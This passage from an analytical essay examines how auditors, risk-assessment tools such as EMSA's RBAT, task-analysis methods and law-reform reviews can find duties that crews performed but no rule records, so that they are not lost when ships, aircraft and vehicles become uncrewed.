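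For each paragraph, Cook and colleagues ask which hazard the rule exists to prevent, leaving aside the means it mentions. They call this the *safety intent*. A designer can then propose a different way to prevent the hazard and a test to show that it works. For example, seat belts, airbags or fast-deploying foam might satisfy a rule that the aircraft must protect its occupants in an emergency landing.

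They sort the paragraphs into seven types:

| Type of requirement | Share | Example of a safety intent |
|---|---|---|
| Information to and from the crew | 40.6% | Make sure the crew can respond to unsafe conditions |
| Aerodynamic behaviour | 21.9% | Avoid a crash caused by a spin |
| Systems design | 9.4% | Keep essential functions working after exposure to strong radio fields |
| On-board emergency handling | 9.4% | Stop a fire from spreading unnoticed |
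| Structure | 6.3% | Keep a bird from breaking through the windscreen |
| Accuracy of stated performance | 6.3% | Land within the published distance |
| Repeatability of performance | 6.1% | Avoid any need for exceptional skill or strength |

The percentages are less exact than they look because they are based on 32 entries in an appendix. They also don't match the appendix, which lists three paragraphs under structure and two under systems design, while the published shares are the other way around.

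Asking what a requirement is for can show that it still matters when a more literal reader would drop it. For example, one paragraph is meant to let a pilot put out a fire without leaving the seat to find an extinguisher. Nobody could use the extinguisher on an empty aircraft, so a designer might treat the paragraph as irrelevant. Cook and colleagues keep the aim of putting out the fire and suggest an automatic system to detect and suppress it. They leave open whether an aircraft that carries passengers but no crew should also have an extinguisher that the passengers can reach.

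Another paragraph addresses the danger that a propeller could stop the pilot from controlling the aircraft. If the pilot is remote, a broken blade could still hit the computer that now flies the aircraft, and Cook and colleagues note that designers may have to protect the computer instead. The aircraft seems to comply automatically because the pilot is out of the propeller's way, but the rule written for a person dealt with a hazard that remains after the person leaves, as with the air in a nuclear control room.

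The method is weaker where a paragraph refers to the crew's duties without listing them. Many of the information requirements do this, calling for whatever instruments, warnings and controls the crew need to do their job. In their notes on these paragraphs, Cook and colleagues write that someone needs to define the pilot's duties clearly, and they refer readers to a separate breakdown of functions. The safety intent of a cockpit display is to tell the pilot what the pilot needs to know, so a designer applying it to a machine must already know what the pilot did with the information.

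Some of the missing duties appear in a different document, the hazard assessment that a manufacturer prepares for a new design. Engineers list the ways a system could fail and classify each failure by severity, from minor to catastrophic. Traditionally, they could lower the classification if the pilot could step in. Cook and colleagues describe a failure classified as minor for this reason, with a permitted likelihood of 10⁻³. If removing the pilot makes it catastrophic, the limit becomes 10⁻⁷, which is 10,000 times stricter. They use the example to oppose a proposal to tighten every target tenfold, because the existing procedure already makes a larger adjustment where one is needed.

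Their argument is convincing for failures that the engineers have listed. It also suggests searching old assessments for places that give credit for the pilot's intervention, because each one describes something the pilot was expected to do, whether or not a rule required it. But a hazard assessment deals with failures of the aircraft. If the pilot of a working aircraft notices that a passenger is having a stroke and helps, no entry for a failed component will record that help.

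### Whether existing aviation rules are enough

Cook and colleagues believe regulators can apply Part 23 to a wide variety of uncrewed aircraft without making new rules, although some designs may need special conditions. Martos and Duerksen (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They found both the current rules and the FAA's proposed ones inadequate for the long term, which they define as more than ten years ahead. They worked for the company Eagleworks, and their findings are not FAA policy.

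Cook and colleagues reviewed design standards for light aeroplanes and left out pilot qualifications, command authority and operating rules. Martos and Duerksen reviewed the rules for certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and operating flights, and applied them to a remotely piloted aircraft that can take off vertically. They proposed combining the intent of the aeroplane and helicopter design standards for it. Existing design rules may therefore be good enough for an uncrewed light aeroplane today, while the whole body of rules is a poor fit for Martos and Duerksen's aircraft.

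A more serious disagreement is over how a regulator would know that a list of functions is complete. Part 23 requires each intended function of an aircraft to work in all the conditions the aircraft is approved for, but it does not specify which functions an aircraft must have. Cook and colleagues accept that it is hard to prove that a list is complete and correct, and that no industry guidelines yet deal with the enormous number of situations an aircraft might meet. But they deny that this leaves a gap in certification, because they think the operating rules provide enough oversight.

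But they had excluded the operating rules from their review. Martos and Duerksen looked at only some of these rules because there were too many to examine in full. They report that an FAA advisory committee on drones reviewed several parts of the regulations in detail and counted more than 3,200 items in the general operating rules alone. The committee recommended a new set of rules for drones. Even a complete reading would show only that the aircraft can do everything the operating rules require. Cook and colleagues hold that the actions needed to satisfy the rules and complete the mission are the same with or without a crew, and that only who or what performs them changes. Tasks that pilots perform but no rule mentions are easily lost when the work is reassigned, because they aren't on the list of tasks to assign.

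Martos and Duerksen argue that the rules for pilots and for aircraft have to change together, since more automation alters what a pilot needs to know. If one office removes a skill from the pilot's test because the aircraft will handle that task, but another office does not require the aircraft to handle it, the reform itself leaves the task covered by no rule.

Weight and balance calculations are a good test of this danger. Pilots must show they can work out whether an aircraft's load is within safe limits, but Martos and Duerksen doubt that doing so with pencil, paper and a basic calculator has much to do with real flying. They asked three licensed pilots to do the calculation without automation, and all three got it wrong. Pilots would probably lose very little arithmetic skill if the licence test dropped the manual calculation. However, someone who has to do it has a reason to look at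 the cargo, and may see that a crate is heavier than its labelled weight or isn't tied down, which a program that adds up the declared weights will miss.

In the same simulator study, three people with no flying experience flew more safely and precisely with a more automated system than the three licensed pilots did with a less automated one. With three people in each group, the result is only suggestive. Martos and Duerksen had also already studied and recommended this kind of automation, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. The study tested tasks that they had chosen in advance, such as an approach, a hover and a battery failure, so it could not have revealed a duty that nobody had thought to include.

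### Which duties leave a trace

All three audits found more than conflicts. What they found beyond them came from places where the text, or a document behind it, gave away the presence of a person:

| Trace | Example | What an auditor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| A human sense or action | A lookout "by sight and hearing" | Somebody interprets what they see and hear |
| Equipment or a room for people | An alarm on a ship's bridge | Somebody is there to respond |
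| Protection for a person | Keeping the propeller away from the pilot | Whatever replaces the person may need protection too |
| Credit in a hazard assessment | A failure classed as minor because the pilot can intervene | Somebody stops the failure from becoming worse |
| A general standard | "The ordinary practice of seamen" | Training and custom supply duties that the text does not list |

The traces differ in how much they reveal. The propeller rule identifies the hazard, so a designer can start work on it at once. A reference to good seamanship shows the designer only that there is more to find out. A phrase that mentions people may also not describe a duty of theirs. Some requirements in Part 23 mention a "pilot of average skill", which Cook and colleagues read as a demand that the aircraft behave predictably for anyone qualified to fly it, rather than as a demand on pilots.

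Many implicit duties arise because a worker is in a particular place. For example, a truck driver setting out warning triangles may notice a smouldering tyre, but the rule text covers only placing the triangles. An auditor can find such duties only by asking someone who has done the job what else they would see or do there.

Other duties leave no trace in the rules. An auditor reading taxi rules would not find what the driver does at the kerb-side door, because no rule sends the driver to that side of the car. An auditor reading a bank's rules on checking signatures and account numbers would not learn that a clerk may also notice a frightened customer. The more a rule concentrates on results, the less an auditor can learn from it about what people do. Part 23 has stated its requirements in terms of performance since 2017. Cook and colleagues rightly value the freedom this gives designers,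 but an auditor could learn much more about the pilot from an older rule that prescribed a handle within the pilot's reach.

The question auditors are asked matters as much as the text they review. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public to identify federal rules that hinder the development or use of AI. This was in effect a public audit of rule texts, designed to find only conflicts between the rules and AI. A company could name a rule that required a human signature, but it had no reason to mention that the person signing used to read the document first and sometimes refused. To learn that, an official would have to ask what the human requirement had been achieving, which is close to the question about safety intent.

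### Reading rules by machine

Software can help with audits because they involve so much reading. *Application of Natural Language Processing to NRC Regulatory Documents* (Hathaway, 2024) describes several techniques tried at the NRC to speed up licensing reviews. None was designed to find gaps, but they show what simpler machine reading can and cannot contribute to an audit.

One tool extracts references to regulations by searching for patterns of characters, such as a number followed by "CFR" and another number. Hathaway used it on the agency's regulatory guides to map which documents cite which others. An auditor could use such a map to trace the consequences of changing a rule. The tool also records the page and sentence where each reference occurs, so a person can check the results quickly.

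A second tool ranks the guides by how closely their vocabulary resembles that of a new application. It gives each word in a document a weight:

weight = (occurrences of the word ÷ words in the document) × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

A word that is frequent in one guide and rare in the others gets a high weight. The program represents each document as a list of these weights and compares the lists. This works well for finding the guide on a topic such as fracture toughness, but it is badly suited to finding human roles. If the word "operator" appeared in every guide, the fraction inside the logarithm would be 1, so the logarithm and the word's weight would both be 0. The method is even less suited to finding unwritten duties, since they contribute no words to weigh.

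Hathaway also trained BERT, a language model from Google, on the NRC's regulations by hiding words and having the model predict them. This kind of training lets a program account for meaning as well as word counts. But a model trained only on the regulations would have little basis for suggesting what technicians notice on their rounds. Current language models are trained on a wide range of other writing, including workers' descriptions of their own jobs, so they could plausibly propose duties that the rules leave out.

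Before relying on a model for an audit, an agency would need to measure the model's errors. The NRC's own assessment offers a benchmark for conflicts and unclear rules. Testers could give a model the roughly 500 guides and count how many of the 71 it flagged and how many others it flagged by mistake. A person would have to check the apparent mistakes, because the institute's researchers may have missed some gaps.

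Voids have no such answer key, but testers could make a partial one by deleting existing rules. For instance, they could remove the requirement for warning devices from the trucking regulations and check whether the model notices that nobody has to warn traffic about a stopped truck. The model might remember the deleted rule from its training data, so a good score would not prove that it could find a duty nobody had ever written down. A low score would be more informative, because a model that misses a duty described in its training data is unlikely to find an unwritten one, such as the duty involving the kerb-side door.

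## Breaking a role into functions

*Functional decomposition* breaks a role or mission into functions, so an analyst can list a task whether or not anyone has written a rule about it. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned a detailed example for autonomous ships, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). An early report on the project, EMSA's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020), uses an engineering standard's definition of a function as a purpose that can be described "without reference to the physical means of achieving it". For example, detecting other vessels is a function, whether the means is a sailor looking through binoculars, a radar or a camera.

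### From a voyage to a single action

When the project began in August 2020, no specific rules existed for approving autonomous ships, and each flag state could judge a design in its own way. EMSA hired DNV, a company that certifies ships, to build a tool that national authorities in the EU could share.

Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2024), in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, set out 19 steps, which they last revised in version 4.2 of April 2025. Analysts first build a *mission model*, which divides a voyage into phases and each phase into operations. They then turn to a *function tree*, a branching list of what a ship must be able to do, and pick out the functions that each operation needs. The branches end in *control actions*, which are specific enough to assign to one performer. For docking, the result looks like this:

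- Mission: carry cargo safely and on time from port X to port Y
  - Phase: arrival in port
    - Operation: docking
      - Control function: manoeuvring
        - Control actions: adjust speed, adjust heading

The ready-made mission model names 14 kinds of emergency task that are easy to forget when planning a normal voyage, including rescuing someone who has fallen overboard and assisting a vessel in distress. A designer who goes through it has to consider how a crewless ship would help, even if a lawyer thinks article 98 does not bind a ship with no master on board. The last entry is for abnormal situations the others do not cover, and the analysts have to fill it from their own knowledge.

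To keep descriptions consistent, the method includes a list of more than a hundred verbs in four groups: acquiring information ("detect", "hear"), analysing it ("compare", "interpret"), making decisions ("plan", "select") and acting ("steer", "extinguish"). About 80 are for actions and only six for decisions. None means "refuse", "doubt" or "help", although many implicit duties consist of doing these things. Analysts may describe functions in their own words, so anyone looking for voids could add these verbs and try them on each operation.

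Next, the analysts assign every control action to one *agent*, a person or a piece of software. If two agents seem to share an action, the analysts divide it until one agent performs each part. If that becomes too detailed, they name the agent that makes the decision. This helps them find implicit duties, because a phrase such as "the bridge team keeps watch" can hide several tasks that different people used to do.

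The analysts then consider how each action could go wrong, using eight prompts such as "not provided" and "stops too soon". With six types of cause, from hardware faults to sabotage, a single function can produce 48 combinations, and much of the guidance is about which ones to skip. In the main worked example, the propulsion system fails to slow the ship in harbour and the ship hits the dock. The analysts rate the worst credible outcome and how often the ship meets the conditions that make it possible. Finally, they count the measures that could still prevent the accident. They rate a system's built-in ability to recover from its own faults as "moderate" at most, and raise the rating by one level for each independent measure. *RBAT Part 3 Final Report* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) lists as a strength that none of this requires estimating how often a system will fail, which is very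 hard to do for software.

This procedure can reveal dangers that a quick review would miss. Suppose an autonomous ship keeps below five knots in harbour. At that speed, a collision with another ship would probably injure people but not kill them. A collision with a kayak could still be fatal, and a kayak may not appear on radar, so no alarm would sound. Kvinnesland and colleagues conclude that the kayak may be the greater remaining risk, even though the ship meets fewer kayaks than other ships. On a crewed ship, a sailor might see the paddler and shout a warning.

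But RBAT is a tool for assessing risk, not for finding missing rules. Its users look for ways a listed action could fail, and while they examine one function they assume that the others work. The analysis therefore cannot consider the failure of a task that nobody listed. Kvinnesland and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete analysis can leave omissions in a specification, and that no fault detector will catch them. The worksheets also have no column for the rule that requires an action or for the person legally responsible for it.

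Analysts come closest to looking for implicit duties near the end, when a risk is still rated "medium". They compare the scenario with the same failure on a normally crewed ship, and may accept the risk if the two are equivalent. For a fair comparison, they have to work out what the crew would have done.

### Trials on three ship designs

EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022) describes how DNV tried an earlier version on three imaginary fleets. One consisted of three uncrewed cargo ships on short coastal routes, and another of ten small uncrewed passenger ferries in Oslo. The third had three car ferries with a small crew on board and an engineer supervising the engines from shore. Five DNV consultants and engineers held a half-day workshop on each fleet in February 2022. They did not have time to discuss every function together, so they analysed the rest at their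 desks afterwards.

The worst credible outcome was usually several deaths, which is unsurprising for ships that might collide with a passenger vessel. The team also found it hard to identify more than two independent safety measures for a failure, especially for a broad function such as "perform navigation". Navigation involves so many systems that few others are left to serve as independent safety measures.

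For the Oslo ferry, the team considered a navigation system that produces plausible but wrong values. This fault would not set off an alarm, and the remote operator was only expected to respond to alarms, so recovery depended on the system itself. The team rated the risk high. For the cargo ship, they considered a hardware fault that stopped it from detecting objects. A remote operator was watching continuously and could intervene, or the ship could hold its position or drop anchor. They rated this risk medium. The cases also differ in the type of fault and the level of detail, so comparing them does not show how much of the difference in ratings came from having someone watch.

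The trials led to useful changes. For example, the developers added a column for restrictions such as speed limits, which the early version did not cover systematically. According to EMSA's report, the tool could identify the main safety challenges of autonomous ships. But the developers were testing their own method, and they wanted to learn whether it could distinguish levels of risk, handle different designs and prompt discussion of critical functions. They did not compare the function list with what crews do, so the trials did not measure how many tasks the list misses.

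Finding voids takes more than naming who performs each function, as the car ferry design shows. Its staffing tables list "passenger handling" as a responsibility of the two crew members on board and of the engineer on shore. The engineer could speak to passengers over a loudspeaker but could not help one into a life jacket.

### Filling in the coverage table

A list of functions becomes a search for voids when the analyst adds three steps for each control action:

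1. Look for a rule that requires the action, and record which texts the search covered.
2. Name the duty-holder once the crew has gone.
3. Mark the rule cell as a specific rule, a general standard or nothing.

In this example, a container ship with no crew is unloading at a quay. The ship, the port and its rules are invented. The first six actions come from the outline of a cargo operation in EMSA's 2020 framework. A deckhand might mention the other six.

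| Control action | Who or what does it now | Rule | Duty-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the ship's stability | Ship's software | Specific rule | Shipowner |
| Pump ballast water to keep the ship level | Ship's software | Specific rule | Shipowner |
| Agree the unloading order with the crane driver | Remote operator | Specific rule | Shipowner |
| Release the fastenings on the containers | Terminal workers | Specific rule | Terminal company |
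| Lift the containers ashore | Crane driver | Specific rule | Terminal company |
| Report to the port officer | Ship's software | Specific rule | Shipowner |
| Adjust the mooring lines as the ship rises | Automatic winches | General standard | Shipowner |
| Keep people out from under the load | Terminal workers | General standard | Terminal company |
| Stop work when the wind is too strong | Crane driver | General standard | Unclear |
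| Notice liquid leaking from a container | Nobody | — | — |
| Warn the crane driver that a container has caught on its neighbour | Nobody | — | — |
| Tell the truck driver that a container was damaged | Nobody | — | — |

Of the 12 actions, six have a specific rule, three have only a general standard, and three have no rule and are possible voids. Eight of the 12 have a clear duty-holder. Stopping work because of wind is a different kind of problem. Somebody does it, but the shipowner and the terminal company could each argue that the decision belonged to the other.

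Even an excellent risk assessment of the first nine rows could miss the leaking container. If someone added the leak to the list, RBAT would require the analysts to assign an agent to detect it, which might lead the designer to install a sensor. The coverage table adds the legal questions of who must keep that sensor working and whether anyone would break a rule by removing it to save money.

An analyst needs to examine the general standards more closely before treating those rows as covered. Suppose the invented port requires ships to be "safely moored". The winches keep the lines at the right tension, but a deckhand who used to adjust them by hand would also have seen a line fraying against the edge of the quay. Splitting the row into adjusting the tension and noticing wear shows that no person or machine now does the second.

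The level of detail therefore affects how many voids an analyst can find. A table with a single row for "unload the cargo" would show a specific rule and a duty-holder, and no empty cells. Kvinnesland and colleagues warn of a similar effect in risk assessment, where a broad function takes on the risk of its most critical part and finding that part may require a closer analysis. In a coverage table, an analyst can reasonably stop at an action that one person could do, or forget to do, without affecting the rest of the row.

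### Functions in the air

Aviation researchers have produced longer lists. In *A Systematic Approach to Developing Paths Towards Airborne Vehicle Autonomy*, a report for NASA, Vajda and Maris (2021) first asked what functions a human pilot performs. They started from the high-level functions in an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, added others for aircraft without pilots, and then broke each function down into the decisions it involves.

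Their appendices contain 46 numbered functions, many with detailed sub-steps that few pilots would spell out when describing their own thinking. To deal with weather, for example, the system gathers forecasts and sensor data and compares the conditions ahead with what the aircraft can withstand. If there is a problem, it checks whether changing a setting, such as turning on the ice protection, would solve it, and asks for a new route only if that fails.

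Vajda and Maris call for "a complete analysis of all tasks normally performed by pilots" before automation takes them over, but entry 37 on their list is "Etc...". It follows several entries about managing equipment such as the brakes and the fuel system, so most engineers could guess what belongs there. Other omissions are harder to guess. Passengers appear only once, in an entry about how much turbulence the aircraft should accept for their comfort. No entry covers a passenger who falls ill or a smell of burning in the cabin. Vajda and Maris deliberately concentrated on decisions about flying and left out cargo handling, so these omissions don't make the list bad for its purpose, but they would matter if a manufacturer used it as the first column of a coverage table.

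Vajda and Maris also entered their functions into an *ontology*, a database that records how concepts relate to one another, to expose dependencies that nobody had stated. This can help find a missing function if another function needs its result. For example, a system cannot plan a route around a storm unless something detects the storm. But no other function on the list depends on helping a sick passenger, so the software would not flag that function if it were missing.

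Dividing a function into mental steps can show more precisely what is lost when the pilot is removed. In *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues use four steps: acquire information, assess its impact, plan a solution and carry it out. Their example is keeping aircraft apart, which air traffic controllers and pilots share today. A pilot on board must "see and avoid" other traffic. A remote pilot can still plan a turn and send the command, but something else has to see the other aircraft.

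If the radio link fails, the remote pilot can do none of this and the aircraft must operate on its own. Sakakeeny and colleagues therefore want the allocation of functions to change with the circumstances. They describe one remote pilot in charge of four aircraft: one has just taken off, one is cruising, one is taxiing and one is joining the traffic at a small airfield with no control tower. Each may have a different type of radio link. A coverage table for such an operation needs separate entries for normal flight and for a lost link, since a duty-holder may be able to act in only one of those states.

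The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) similarly holds that specific tasks are automated, not the aircraft as a whole, and it discourages broad terms such as "autonomous aircraft". It sorts automation into four categories. *Assistive* automation helps a pilot who still performs the task. *Supervised* automation performs the task while the pilot watches and can take over. *Alternative* automation does not need watching while it operates, but the pilot may have to do the task in some conditions. *Autonomous* automation leaves the pilot no means of doing the task, so it must behave appropriately in every condition.

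These categories make it harder to overlook a task than a general claim that an aircraft flies itself would. An aircraft could have autonomous engine control but only assistive navigation, and the manufacturer would have to explain each. The FAA also wants one organisation to take responsibility for the entire system, including control stations and services on the ground. A coverage table could then list that organisation as the duty-holder for tasks that no supplier has taken on. Lawyers approach the same allocation by starting with a list of the pilot's legal duties.

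The framework also includes the pilot's function of managing situations that neither the designer nor the operator anticipated, using whatever is available. An analyst can write "deal with the unexpected" in a table, but cannot divide it into control actions without already knowing what will happen. The FAA adds that no method yet exists for working out which of a pilot's knowledge and skills may no longer be needed.

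### Three ways to analyse a task

A function tree depends on what the analysts who build it know about the job. They can learn more through several established methods, which reveal different kinds of duty.

*Hierarchical task analysis* dates from the 1960s. The analyst divides a goal, such as unloading a ship, into smaller goals. Each level has a plan that states the order of the steps and the conditions for doing them, for example "release the fastenings only after the crane is in position". The analyst stops when more detail would serve no purpose. The information can come from manuals, interviews or watching people work. This method describes visible steps clearly, but the analyst can easily miss a deckhand's glance at a dripping container, because the glance usually leads to no action.

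*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of methods for finding out what experienced people notice, how they interpret it and how they decide. The analyst might ask the deckhand what a dangerous leak looks like, what else it could be and when it is worth stopping the crane. The answers can reveal judgements and exceptions that no manual contains, but they depend on a good interviewer and on workers who remember and are willing to talk.

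*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In their *STPA Handbook* (2018), Nancy Leveson and John Thomas tell analysts to start by listing unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them. The analysts then diagram who or what controls each process and what information comes back to the controller. For each control action, they consider four ways to cause a hazard: failing to give it, giving it when it is harmful, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Most of RBAT's prompts closely resemble these.

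STPA can expose a duty that nobody has mentioned. In the invented port, an analyst who draws the crane driver's sources of information would find that the driver can't see the far side of a container. On a crewed ship, a deckhand supplied the missing information by shouting. Without a crew, the drawing shows no source for it, and the analyst can find this gap by asking how the driver knows that the container is free.

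| Method | Starting point | Duties it brings out best | Duties it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical task analysis | The goal of the job | Visible steps, their order and conditions | Noticing and judging, when no visible step follows |
| Cognitive task analysis | People with experience | Warning signs, judgements and exceptions | Habits that the interviewer does not reach |
| STPA | Losses to prevent | Missing controls and missing information | Harms outside the list of losses |

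The methods work best together. An STPA team that has listed injuries, damage and pollution might never consider the truck driver who collects a damaged container. A deckhand who has argued with truck drivers about dents would probably mention that driver. The deckhand may not think of the shout to the crane driver as part of the job, but an STPA analysis could reveal it.

### What experts leave out

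The main objection to functional decomposition is that most of these methods depend on people describing their work. With practice, people do many things without noticing, so they cannot list them.

Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, the work described in manuals and assumed by managers, from *work as done*, the work people actually do. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, apply the distinction to AI. They argue that an organisation usually gives an AI system the written procedure, while its experienced staff also rely on exceptions, judgements and memories of past failures. Their example is a policy of showing empathy to an upset customer before discussing a solution. Repeated sympathy made things worse with one customer, who wanted to know how much the refund would be. A person might learn from this to start by finding out what a customer needs, but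 the policy would stay the same.

The best-known measurements of what experts omit come from surgery. For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Richard Clark, an educational psychologist at the University of Southern California, and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt in the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, and five had instruments and visual aids to hand. The researchers questioned the tenth using cognitive task analysis, and another surgeon approved the resulting account. The surgeons who relied on memory alone left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps in that account. Having the instruments to hand appeared to help the other five describe the procedure more completely.

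A later study with Clark among its authors, by Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014), examined how surgeons teach a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the neck that lets a patient breathe. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it. They then used cognitive task analysis with these three and three other surgeons to compile a standard list of 46 steps. On average, the teaching sessions omitted a large share of each type:

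| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts explained both what to do and how to do it for only 13% of the actions. Interviews helped, but the surgeons described an average of only 44% of the steps before the interviewer began to probe and 66% with probing. A typical expert's account still left out a third of the steps, which is a good reason to interview several people.

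These studies are small, and their percentages should not be carried over to ships or taxis. Surgeons who are teaching may skip a step because they assume the trainee knows it. The researchers also built their standard for comparison from the same kind of interview they were evaluating, which favours that method. But a step that no surgeon mentioned would be missing from that standard, so the true omission rate could be higher. A night watch at sea is much more open-ended than a cricothyrotomy, which has a clear beginning and end, so there is little reason to expect a sailor to describe a watch more completely than surgeons describe the procedure.

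The surgeons described actions better than decisions, and a function list compiled from similar descriptions would probably have the same bias. A designer would learn from that list that the crew adjusts the mooring lines, but could easily miss how they judge that a line is about to break.

### Watching people and asking about real events

The obvious way to find duties that no rule covers is to watch people work. An observer on the quay can see a deckhand walk round to the far side of a container and ask why, even if the deckhand would never have mentioned it. Li and Zhao cite a classic study by the anthropologist Julian Orr, who accompanied photocopier technicians. The technicians diagnosed faults by improvising and telling each other stories about difficult machines, which preserved cases that the official documents left out. Someone who had read only the repair manual would not have known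 that these conversations were part of the work.

An observer can't see a person decide that something is harmless, and may wait months to see a fire or a rescue. Recordings and reports of what crews do in flight can cover far more hours, but they also have gaps.

Interviewers can learn about rarer events with the *critical decision method*, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed while studying fire commanders. The interviewer asks about one difficult incident that the person handled, establishes what happened and when, and returns to each point where the person made a judgement. The interviewer might ask what the person saw or heard, what else they considered doing and what a beginner would have missed. On the invented ship, it would be better to start by asking a deckhand about the last time they made the crane stop than by asking for a list of the tasks in unloading.

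Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this method with 17 experienced nurses who cared for premature babies, and published the results as *Critical Decision Method* in 1993. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before tests confirmed it, but found it hard to explain how. The interviews drew out 70 warning signs, 25 of which were not in the medical literature of the time. This is stronger evidence than the surgical studies that interviews can uncover implicit duties, because the researchers compared what people knew with what others had written down. An analyst makes a similar comparison between a deckhand's account and the rules of a port.

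Li and Zhao suggest that the interviewer also ask for a case in which the usual rule worked and a similar one in which it failed, then look for the one difference between them. A crane driver might say that unloading in a strong wind was fine with full containers but nearly caused an accident with empty ones. The analyst could then add "check whether the container is empty" to the table. The method is still a proposal, though it builds on older interview techniques that also compare contrasting cases.

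Workers may also have reasons to keep quiet. Li and Zhao point out that employees often withhold what they know about failures if speaking up seems risky, and that a lasting record that names them can make this worse. A deckhand who regularly breaks a rule to keep the unloading safe has little to gain from telling the shipowner, and even less if the interviewer is collecting information to automate the deckhand's job. Interviewers can promise not to record names, and the employer can agree not to punish anyone for what they describe, but workers would still have reason to withhold information that could be used to automate their jobs.

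The FAA warns that pilots who routinely use automation may not get enough practice to keep up the skills they need to fly without it. People who stop doing a task are also likely to get worse at describing it, so a shipowner planning to remove the crew should interview the deckhands while they are still unloading ships.

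## Listing the legal duties of a pilot or driver

Legislation already names many of the things a pilot or driver must do, so lawyers can start listing them without interviewing anyone. Law-reform bodies have done this in reviews of aviation and driving. Their method has four steps:

1. List every power and duty that the law gives to one role.
2. Suppose that nobody fills the role.
3. Decide who or what should take over each power and duty.
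4. Publish the proposals and ask the public what is wrong or missing.

A review like this starts from one person, the pilot or driver, and lists that person's duties from many rule books, whereas a text audit starts from the rules. The reviewers then have to look for a new holder for every duty on the list.

The fullest example is the Law Commission's three-year review of aviation, which the Department for Transport and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, asked for. The Commission consulted the public in February 2024 and April 2025, and published its final report on 20 May 2026. Much of the review is about VTOLs, aircraft that take off and land vertically and would carry up to ten people on short trips. The VTOL chapter of the first consultation paper, *Aviation autonomy* (2024), starts from the worry that parts of the pilot's role might be "overlooked when their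 responsibilities are transferred elsewhere".

### What the law expects of a pilot

The Commission found the pilot's duties in at least seven pieces of legislation, including one with "railways" in its title. The two broadest duties are to operate the aircraft safely and to keep everyone and everything on board safe. Before take-off, the pilot must also be satisfied that the aircraft is airworthy, that its weight and balance are within limits and that the baggage is secure. The pilot must make sure passengers have fastened their seat belts and know how to use the life jackets. Other duties are to turn away anyone dangerously drunk, stay sober and report certain incidents.

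Several duties assume that the pilot is on board. The commander (the legal term for the pilot in charge of a commercial flight) is responsible for the passengers from boarding the aircraft until leaving it at the end of the flight. Read literally, this rule would never make a pilot in a control centre responsible for the passengers. Under the interception rules, if a military aircraft takes up a position slightly above and ahead, rocks its wings and flashes its lights, the pilot must recognise this as an order to follow and rock the wings in reply.

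The list also includes a general standard, "airmanship", which applicants for a licence must demonstrate. The regulations define it as the consistent use of good judgement and well-developed knowledge, skills and attitudes. The Commission listed airmanship among the pilot's qualifications rather than the pilot's duties, and did not ask who should take it over.

When someone oversees an aircraft from the ground, the Law Commission would keep the pilot's role and give it to that person. According to the summary of its final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), anyone who oversees an aircraft and can change its course at any time counts as its remote pilot, and on a commercial flight the remote pilot should have the commander's responsibilities. Boeing and the aircraft developer Wisk have described "multi-vehicle supervisors" who could override an aircraft but would not, in the companies' view,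 function as remote pilots. Under the Commission's approach they would still be remote pilots, so a company could not avoid the pilot's duties by renaming the job.

### Keeping order from the ground

The pilot's role is hardest to move to the ground where it involves dealing with passengers. The Civil Aviation Act 1982 lets the commander restrain a person who endangers the aircraft, or hand them to the police after landing. Other people on board may help if the commander asks, or act on their own if this is immediately necessary for safety. The Act's definition of a pilot-in-command mentions "any other pilot in the aircraft", which suggests Parliament expected at least one pilot to be on board. If a remote pilot lacked these powers, there might be nobody who could authorise a restraint.

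The Commission recommends giving the commander's powers to the remote pilot, who could then authorise cabin crew or, if there are none, passengers. If people on board cannot reach the pilot, passengers could still do what is immediately necessary for safety, and cabin crew could also use the commander's other powers, such as the power to keep good order.

These recommendations make restraint lawful, but they do not oblige anyone to restrain a passenger. On an aircraft with no crew, the remote pilot could speak to a violent passenger, divert the flight and have police waiting. Only the other passengers could hold the person down, and they might be too old or too young to do it. The Commission recognised in 2024 that this could be more dangerous for passengers who have no crew to support them. A coverage table would now show a rule and a named person for "authorise restraint", but neither for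 "physically restrain the passenger".

In 2024 the Commission proposed making the operator responsible, through ground staff, for keeping drunk passengers off the aircraft, because it thought a remote pilot could not realistically judge who was drunk. In 2026 it instead gave the responsibility to the remote pilot, who has the final authority to refuse to start the flight. This makes one person clearly answerable, but the pilot may be in another city, unable to smell alcohol on anyone's breath, and would have to rely on ground staff. The Commission acknowledges that it is not yet clear whether these flights will have ground staff.

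The Commission also recommends that passengers be able to contact a member of crew at all times. On an ordinary flight, a worried passenger can call out or press a button, and someone comes. Answering is an implicit duty, which the Commission found by looking at railways, where British operators must give passengers a suitable way to reach someone who can act in an emergency. The Commission would make the aircraft operator responsible for this contact. Passengers would reach the remote pilot only through crew members, because the pilot will need periods without distraction. Other analysts could use the same technique, since a duty that nobody had to write down in one industry may already be in another's rules.

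### Two questions the law had never faced

Almost no law covers one person piloting several aircraft. The only specific ban the Commission knew of applies to the lowest-risk drone flights. The Commission recommends that, if the CAA allows the practice, the regulations state that one remote pilot can serve several aircraft at once.

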